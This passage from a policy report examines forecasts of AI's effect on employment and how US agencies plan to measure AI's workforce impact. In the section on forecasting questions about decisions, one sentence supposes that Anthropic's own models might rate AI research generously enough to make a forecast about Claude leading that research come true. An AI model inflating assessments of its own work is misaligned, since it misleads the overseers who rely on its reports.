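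Karger and colleagues used the conditional forecasts to find out what economists disagree about. Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario accounted for about 40% of the total variance in the forecasts of participation in 2050, while disagreement about which scenario was likely accounted for 0.2%. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of capable AI. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, had instead argued that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics".

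The evidence against Cunningham is weaker than it looks from those percentages. The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement over which of the two is more likely as disagreement about effects. Each scenario also covers both office work and robotics, so two economists who imagine rapid progress may have different machines in mind, although the economists' written explanations suggest that they mostly understood the scenarios similarly. Finally, the economists who took part may not represent the people in AI companies who expect the fastest progress.

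Conditional forecasts are also harder to check. Only one scenario can happen, so no one can test the forecasts for the other two. Someone must also decide which scenario has happened. Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that, at the end of 2030, a panel of experts would choose a given scenario more often than the others.

A small change to that rule changes what the numbers mean. For its regular expert panel, LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what *share* of panelists would choose each scenario, and the average answer for rapid progress was 23%. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it first reported this as a plain probability and later corrected it. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress and 48% moderate, the average answer for rapid progress would be 23%, but its chance of being the most popular choice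 would be zero.

### Metaculus and questions that leave out AI

On the forecasting website Metaculus, anyone can submit a forecast and update it as news arrives. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* combines these forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. In mid-October 2026, the median forecasts were that total US employment would rise 1% above its 2025 level by 2027, then fall to 0.5% below that level by 2030 and 4% below it by 2035. Forecasters also expected unemployment among new graduates to more than double between 2025 and 2035.

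These figures are less pessimistic than they may seem when compared with the economists' participation forecasts, because employment also depends on population. If participation fell from 62.6% to 61.0% by 2030 while the adult population grew by 3% and the unemployment rate stayed the same, employment would rise by 0.4%.

Metaculus resolves questions about single occupations using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual occupational statistics. If the Bureau changes its categories, Metaculus will convert the new figures back to the 2025 categories. Otherwise, a forecast of falling software developer employment could come true only because the Bureau had moved some developers into a new category for people who supervise AI agents. The conversion can't remove every problem, and the Bureau advises caution when using these statistics to follow trends.

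The forecasters' expectations differ from exposure scores for some occupations. They expect only a mild decline for teachers, who have high scores, because parents and schools will want a person in the classroom. They also expect robots to take over more of warehouse workers' work by 2035, even though these workers have low scores. If these forecasts prove more accurate than the scores, that would be evidence that demand for human contact and progress in robotics matter as much as what a language model can do.

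The questions are easy to resolve because they don't ask whether AI caused a change. Metaculus argues that AI is the main reason for the expected decline, citing forecasters' written explanations and the Bureau's projection of about 3% growth over a decade, which it treats as a baseline with little or no AI. But the Bureau and the forecasters may also disagree about immigration or the risk of a recession, so the seven-point gap by 2035 doesn't measure AI's effect.

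Metaculus has therefore added conditional questions, one about employment if the economy keeps growing and another about employment if AI stops improving on benchmarks. If forecasters expect employment to fall 4% overall but only 1% if AI stops improving, further AI progress would explain most of the expected decline. Metaculus planned to publish the comparison in a later update. The comparison would show what forecasters believe about AI's effect, but those beliefs could be wrong.

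### One survey, two dates 69 years apart

A forecast can also change when the question is reworded but keeps nearly the same meaning. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. In one question, AI Impacts asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and in another, when every occupation would be fully automatable.

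| What machines could do | 50% date in the 2022 survey | 50% date in the 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. The forecast dates for these two milestones should therefore be close, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which still uses the 2023 results, explains the later date for occupations by stating that full automation also requires economic deployment. This doesn't fit the question, which was about when occupations *could* be automated, not when employers would automate them.

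A more likely explanation is that the two wordings bring different things to mind. "Every task" may suggest a list of things computers are already learning to do, while "every occupation" may make people think of surgeons or priests and look for reasons a machine could never replace them. If so, neither date is a reliable expert forecast of full automation, even though a headline citing 2047 and another citing 2116 could both report the same survey accurately.

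The method of calculation adds more uncertainty. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Researchers fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. For example, a respondent might answer 10% by 2035, 30% by 2045 and 45% by 2075. If the probability keeps rising at the same rate as between the last two answers, it reaches 50% in 2085. If the curve continues to flatten, it might not reach 50% until after 2100.

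Both sets of answers are now out of date because AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023. The first date also shifted by 13 years within a single year, which shows how quickly such forecasts age. Answers to the same survey's narrower questions will be easier to check. For example, respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028.

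### What the alarmed, the patient and the excited disagree about

Tawil sorts views on AI and jobs into three camps. The alarmed, such as Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek, expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade. The patient, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect change to take several decades. The excited, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, expect AI to create more work for people than it removes.

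Some of their disagreement is only about what to count, since people who are alarmed can point to gross job losses and people who are excited can point to a net gain. Andreessen's claim that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will" is defensible only as a claim about net employment, because machines did replace telephone operators and hand-weavers.

Some events would also fit both the alarmed and the patient views. The patient accept that jobs such as customer service will probably decline a lot within fifteen years, and half of all entry-level office jobs, narrowly defined, could disappear without a collapse in overall demand for labour. But unemployment of 10–20% by 2030 would contradict the patient view, so Amodei's forecast about unemployment is a much better test of the disagreement than his forecast about entry-level jobs.

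Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same statistics. Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the losses, while Andreessen expects record job growth. Total employment in 2035 could settle that dispute, unless a recession or a change in immigration dominated the result.

Employment wouldn't distinguish people who expect slow adoption from those who expect fast adoption and many new jobs as well, because it could grow modestly in either case. A second question about how much people use AI would help. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' study expected people to use generative AI in 10% of working hours in 2030, or 24% if AI progressed rapidly. But this measure would miss people whom AI replaces completely, because they would have no working hours left in which to use it.

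Some members of the excited camp don't make a forecast. The economist David Autor argues that AI could help restore middle-class jobs if people use it well, and describes this as "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible". Slow wage growth wouldn't refute his argument if governments and employers had made poor choices. The argument could become a conditional forecast, for example that wages will grow faster in states that fund a particular kind of training than in states that don't.

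### Questions about decisions and influence

Labour forecasters can use statistics that governments publish, but no agency publishes a comparable figure for how many decisions AI effectively makes, or for how much people's choices affect political outcomes. Companies hold most of the records that could show who decides. Whoever resolved a forecasting question about "human influence" would also have to choose a definition after the event.

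Surveys therefore tend to ask for opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that an expert panel assessed AI's effect on people's ability to make difficult decisions in spring 2026. But people might keep that ability while employers and banks give them fewer decisions to make.

It would be easy to write a question that resolves cleanly but measures the wrong thing. A forecaster could ask whether Anthropic will report by the end of 2027 that Claude "leads" more than half of its AI research. Anyone could check the answer, but a more generous rating by Anthropic's own models could make the forecast come true. A better question about decisions could use the earlier test for loan officers, but someone would have to run it:

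> Will lending staff who approve or reject recommendations from AI software accept more than half of the recommendations that auditors have deliberately made wrong? The answer will come from the first audit that a national financial regulator publishes by 31 December 2029 and that covers at least five lenders, with at least 40 wrong recommendations at each. At least two of three experienced loan officers, working without the software, must have rejected each wrong recommendation. If no regulator publishes such an audit by then, the question is void.

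Having experienced officers check the errors prevents auditors from using ones that hardly anyone would notice. If staff accepted 130 of 200 wrong recommendations, the answer would be yes. No regulator has a duty to run such a test, so the question would probably be void today. A forecaster should therefore also estimate the chance that a regulator will run one.

Influence is harder, because the question has to compare what people wanted with what happened. Public consultations offer one of the few written records of both:

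> This forecast covers the 50 UK government consultations in each of two periods, 2019–2021 and 2027–2029, that received the most responses from individuals and led to a published decision within a year. The forecast is that the share in which the final policy moved towards the change most of those individuals requested will be at least 10 percentage points lower in the later period. Three raters who have not been told the dates will judge each case by majority vote.

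If the government moved towards the public's request in 20 of the 50 earlier cases and 14 of the 50 later ones, the share would fall from 40% to 28% and the forecast would count as correct. But with so few cases, the margin of error on that 12-point fall is about 18 points either way. The fall could easily be due to chance, so it would be only weak evidence for the theory behind the forecast.

A fall could also have causes other than AI, such as a government with a large majority ignoring consultations or campaign groups flooding them with identical letters. Comparing departments that use AI to summarise responses with those that don't would test for displacement more directly, but would leave even fewer cases in each group. It would also cover only one way people influence a government, and would miss the influence they have because the government needs their work and taxes.

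## What official statistics are adding and what they will still miss

Statisticians agreed long ago on who counts as unemployed, so forecasters can settle a question about the unemployment rate. There is no agreed definition of AI-driven displacement. The surveys and data agreements the US government is preparing could fill several gaps in the evidence on work, but they won't supply that definition.

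### How unemployment got a definition

Before 1940, the United States had no regular count of people out of work. Earlier estimates "ranged from guesses to enumerative counts", according to the Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey History*. During the Depression, trade unions and business groups published rival figures that differed by millions. In November 1937, the government asked unemployed people to mail in a card, and about 7.8 million did. A door-to-door check of a sample of households put the true number at nearly 11 million.

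Part of the difficulty was that many surveys had asked people without jobs whether they were able and willing to work. The answer depended on what job and wage a person had in mind and could change from one day to the next. Researchers at the Census Bureau and the Works Progress Administration, a New Deal agency, decided to ask what people were doing instead. *Origins of the Unemployment Rate* (Card 2011) explains that they counted people as unemployed if they had no work and were actively looking for it. The 1937 check was the first survey to use this definition.

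Starting in March 1940, interviewers asked a random sample of households the question every month. The survey, which became the Current Population Survey, was more accurate than the unemployment figures in that year's full census, partly because its interviewers were better trained. Bregger (1984) notes that its basic concepts changed little over 44 years, so figures from different decades are highly comparable.

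Other countries adopted similar rules. The International Conference of Labour Statisticians, which the ILO convenes, agreed definitions of employment and unemployment in 1954. In 1982 it settled on three conditions that most countries still use. A person is unemployed if she has no work, is available for work and is looking for it.

### Why displacement is harder to define

The definition of unemployment works partly because it doesn't depend on why someone is out of work. Suppose one translator loses her job to AI and another loses hers because her employer goes bankrupt. Both count as unemployed if they have recently applied for a job, and both know whether they have. A definition of AI-driven displacement would have to distinguish between them. It would also have to cover a graduate who applies to twenty firms and gets no offers. She can't know whether AI is doing the work they would have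 hired her for, and the firms may not know either.

The meaning of AI also changes within a few years, whereas looking for work meant much the same thing in 1980 as in 1940. Goldschlag lists this change in meaning among the main difficulties of measuring AI's effects. In 2019, the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey described AI as a field "devoted to making machines intelligent" and gave machine vision as an example. For its extra questions in the winter of 2025–26, the Bureau defined generative AI and named ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A factory that uses cameras to sort bottles is using AI by the 2019 definition, but not generative AI by the later one.

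Other conditions for agreement exist. Mass unemployment made the lack of figures a political problem in the 1930s, and AI is now getting similar political attention. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center urged lawmakers to set standard definitions "so that we compare apples to apples" (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts*, 2026).

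The history of unemployment statistics suggests that any standard measure of displacement would be a convention with known omissions. The official unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work. Economists object to this, but they know what the number means. A standard measure of displacement could count the paid hours that people spend on a fixed list of tasks. It would miss new tasks until someone updated the list, and it wouldn't show how much of any fall in hours was due to AI.

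### What the US government is preparing

The table gives the latest known status of the main American plans as of December 2026.

| Plan | Status | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| AI questions in the American Time Use Survey | Due to start in January 2027, but still needed clearance in July 2026 | AI use alongside a record of the person's day |
| Labor Department agreements with technology companies | In place by August 2026 | Company data on AI use and expected adoption |
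| AI Workforce Hub | 41 founding partners by July 2026 | Public and private data in one place |
| Workforce Transparency Act | Introduced in the Senate in May 2026 | A public database of volunteered data |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Introduced in December 2025, Senate hearing in July 2026 | AI questions in federal surveys |
| Redesign of the Current Population Survey | Public update scheduled for October 2026 | New ways to collect the monthly data |

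In the American Time Use Survey, people describe what they did over 24 hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics wants to ask them whether they have used AI tools and for which tasks, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch*. It also wants to compare occupations and see how AI use relates to time spent on work, housework, education and leisure. No other federal survey connects AI use to a full day's activities. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) took comments on the proposal until 8 September. The questions would run for two years, and results for 2027 would probably appear in mid-2028.

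These data could show how AI fits into people's working days, which a yes-or-no question about adoption can't. They would be much less useful for measuring displacement, because nothing in them would connect a client who reports spending ten minutes translating with AI to the translator he used to pay, who reports spending an afternoon looking for work.

The Labor Department is also turning to companies for data. Acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling said that "the government does not have the data" and that large technology companies and employers do, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). He named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among the companies sharing data and said the findings would be public. The Department signed the agreements, rather than its Bureau of Labor Statistics. The data would supplement the Bureau's statistics.

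Those four companies are also partners in the Department's AI Workforce Hub, which will combine public and private data on adoption, productivity and demand for jobs and skills. The Department originally planned to launch it in January 2026 (the Department of Labor's *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America’s workforce*). In April, an official still expected the launch in "the coming months" and hoped the hub would become "the central source of truth for how AI is impacting work" (FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub*). The 41 founding partners listed on the Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page include Walmart, LinkedIn and Ramp. Anthropic and the payroll company ADP are not listed, although their records underlie much of the best evidence on how people use AI and on young workers' employment, respectively.

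Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd's Workforce Transparency Act would give the Labor Department, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau 180 days to create a process for companies to voluntarily share anonymised, aggregated data, according to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*. Agencies could not draw an "adverse inference" from a company's refusal to take part, but the Labor Department could go to court over deliberately false data. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the bill. Warner's earlier bill would require employers to report job losses due to AI.

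The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025) comes closer to what forecasters need. As well as adding survey questions, it would have the Labor Department monitor how people move between jobs that AI affects. It also mentions more accurate occupational forecasts, better access to individual records for researchers, and low-cost "benchmark forecasts". A benchmark could simply assume that each occupation will keep growing at its recent rate. If an elaborate AI forecast is no more accurate than that, its extra assumptions haven't improved it.

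### Falling response rates

Adding questions to official surveys won't help much if fewer people answer them. Axios describes "plummeting response rates" at the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The response rate for the Current Population Survey fell from about 90% in the early 2010s to under 70% by 2025. One aim of the survey's redesign is to let households answer online.

The problem is worse in the main survey of firms' AI use. The Census Bureau sends it to panels of about 200,000 firms, of which 10% to 15% respond. Those 20,000 to 30,000 answers are enough for a national figure but not for much detail. According to Goldschlag, the Bureau withholds about 28% of the state-level figures because publishing them could reveal confidential information.

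A low response rate can also bias the national figure. Suppose 180 out of 1,000 firms use AI, and 15% of them respond to the survey, compared with 10% of the other firms. The survey would then receive 27 answers from users and 82 from non-users, and the estimate of AI use would be 25% instead of 18%. Statisticians can correct for the size and industry of the firms that respond, but not for a greater interest in AI among otherwise similar firms. If that interest fades as AI becomes ordinary, measured adoption could level off while true adoption is still rising.

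### Other countries' surveys

Official surveys elsewhere use different measures of AI adoption. Statistics Canada asked businesses whether they had used AI to produce goods or deliver services over the previous 12 months, and 12% said yes in the second quarter of 2025, twice the share a year earlier. The EU's figure for 2025 was 20%, but its survey covers a broader range of business processes and leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, so the gap doesn't show that European firms are ahead of Canadian ones.

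In 2022, the OECD surveyed both employers and workers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. Asking both sides shows where their accounts differ, but the survey predates the widespread use of chatbots. The ILO's exposure index covers far more countries but doesn't measure adoption.

### Goldschlag's proposals

Existing US surveys mostly use yes-or-no questions about AI and don't link the answers to what happened to a firm's workers, according to *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026). In June 2026, Goldschlag made eleven proposals, most of which build on surveys and records the government already has. Two address the largest gaps in the evidence on employment.

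One possible change is to add occupation to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the Census Bureau compiles from employers' reports to state unemployment insurance systems. These data show employment, earnings, hires and separations by industry, place and age, about nine months after the event. They cover millions of workers but don't show what job each person does. Adding occupation could help settle the conflict between ADP's payroll records, which show a large gap among young workers in exposed jobs, and the Census Bureau's household survey, which shows a small one.

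The Census Bureau could take occupations from federal tax returns, on which people write their job titles. Researchers have shown how to turn those entries into standard codes. But people file a return only once a year, so someone who moved from translating to editing in March might appear under either job. Alternatively, states could require employers to report occupation codes, as Washington state has begun to do. That would be more precise, but coordinating the states would be hard. Neither method would include most freelancers, because unemployment insurance doesn't cover them.

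The other proposal is to link firms' survey answers about AI to the same workforce records. Researchers could then compare hiring at firms that use AI with hiring at firms that don't. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a US think tank, called for both changes at the July hearing.

Linked data would still depend on how well the survey asks about AI use. Suppose firms that use AI heavily hire 10% fewer juniors because of it, but half of the firms that answer yes use it only for the occasional advertisement, with no effect on hiring. The average effect among firms that answer yes would then be a 5% reduction. Linking the data also wouldn't solve the problem that firms choose whether to adopt AI.

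Goldschlag's other nine proposals address narrower problems.

| Proposal | Failure it would repair |
|---|---|
| Detailed AI questions every year in both main business surveys | Long gaps between detailed rounds |
| AI questions in the monthly survey of job openings and turnover | Firms report that AI changed employment, but not by how many hires or layoffs |
| AI questions in the Current Population Survey | No regular official figure for workers' use of AI |
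| Matching AI companies' business customers to official records | Customers of one company do not represent all firms |
| A regular count of likely AI start-ups | Figures for existing firms miss jobs at new ones |
| More links between university and employment records | Small or late samples of recent graduates |
| A standard method for classifying AI companies' usage data | Companies' figures are not comparable |
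| Adding the national directory of new hires to the quarterly data | Delays in seeing a fall in hiring |
| More support for research on confidential records | Published totals can't establish causes |

The directory of new hires could be especially useful for timing. Employers must report a new hire within 20 days, and states pass the reports on at least twice a month. These reports could therefore show a fall in hiring months before total employment changed, though not what caused it.

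### The costs of better data

A statistical agency has to choose between a question that fits current technology and one whose answers it can compare over time. The Census Bureau chose the first when it broadened its AI question in November 2025, which broke its series. Keeping the old wording would have avoided the break, but the answers could still have drifted. A manager who took "AI" to mean robots in 2023 might now think of a chatbot, so her answer could change from no to yes even if her firm had used the same software all along.

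Agencies can reduce the problem by asking both versions for a while. Before the government redesigned the Current Population Survey in 1994, it tested the new questionnaire alongside the old one for 18 months. The Census Bureau could randomly assign half of firms to each version of an AI question for a year, which would show whether the gap between the two sets of answers was stable. Each version would have a smaller sample, though, and response rates are already low.

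Voluntary data from companies have a different weakness. They can mislead even when every participant reports accurately, because companies that are cutting jobs may decline to take part. Suppose AI changes employment at ten companies of equal size. Six grow by 3% and four shrink by 8%, so employment falls by 1.4% overall. If three of the shrinking companies decline to share their data, the remaining seven show growth of 1.4%. Under the Workforce Transparency Act, the government could not hold that refusal against the three companies.

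Official statistics also need public trust. Sonderling expects AI to augment jobs and create new ones, and his department will publish findings on whether it does. His view doesn't mean the findings will be slanted, but critics would have less reason to suspect so if the Department fixed its methods and publication dates in advance. President Trump fired the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025, accusing her without evidence of rigging the data. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a longtime Bureau economist, as commissioner in August 2026.

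Some information will also become harder to collect. Goldschlag suggests asking employers each month how many hires and separations were due to AI, but such answers become less reliable the longer a firm has used AI. If an agency waits until AI is widespread to ask, it will therefore get less reliable answers about the early years.

### Decisions and influence

Nearly all these programmes concern labour. The time-use questions come closest to covering decisions, because they include life outside work. If someone asks a chatbot which mortgage to take, her answers to these questions might show that she used AI for household finances, but not whether she had already made up her mind or simply took the mortgage it suggested.

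Business surveys have the same limit. A firm can report that it uses AI in recruitment without revealing whether a person reads the applications the software rejects. Goldschlag's linked records could show that a bank uses AI, how many loan officers it employs and what it pays them, but not whether those officers ever overrule the software.

None of the programmes measures how much influence people have. The Labor Department's data might eventually show that the government depends less on its citizens' work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence partly because of that kind of decline. To find out whether the government had also become less responsive to its citizens, researchers would need records of what people asked for and what the government did.
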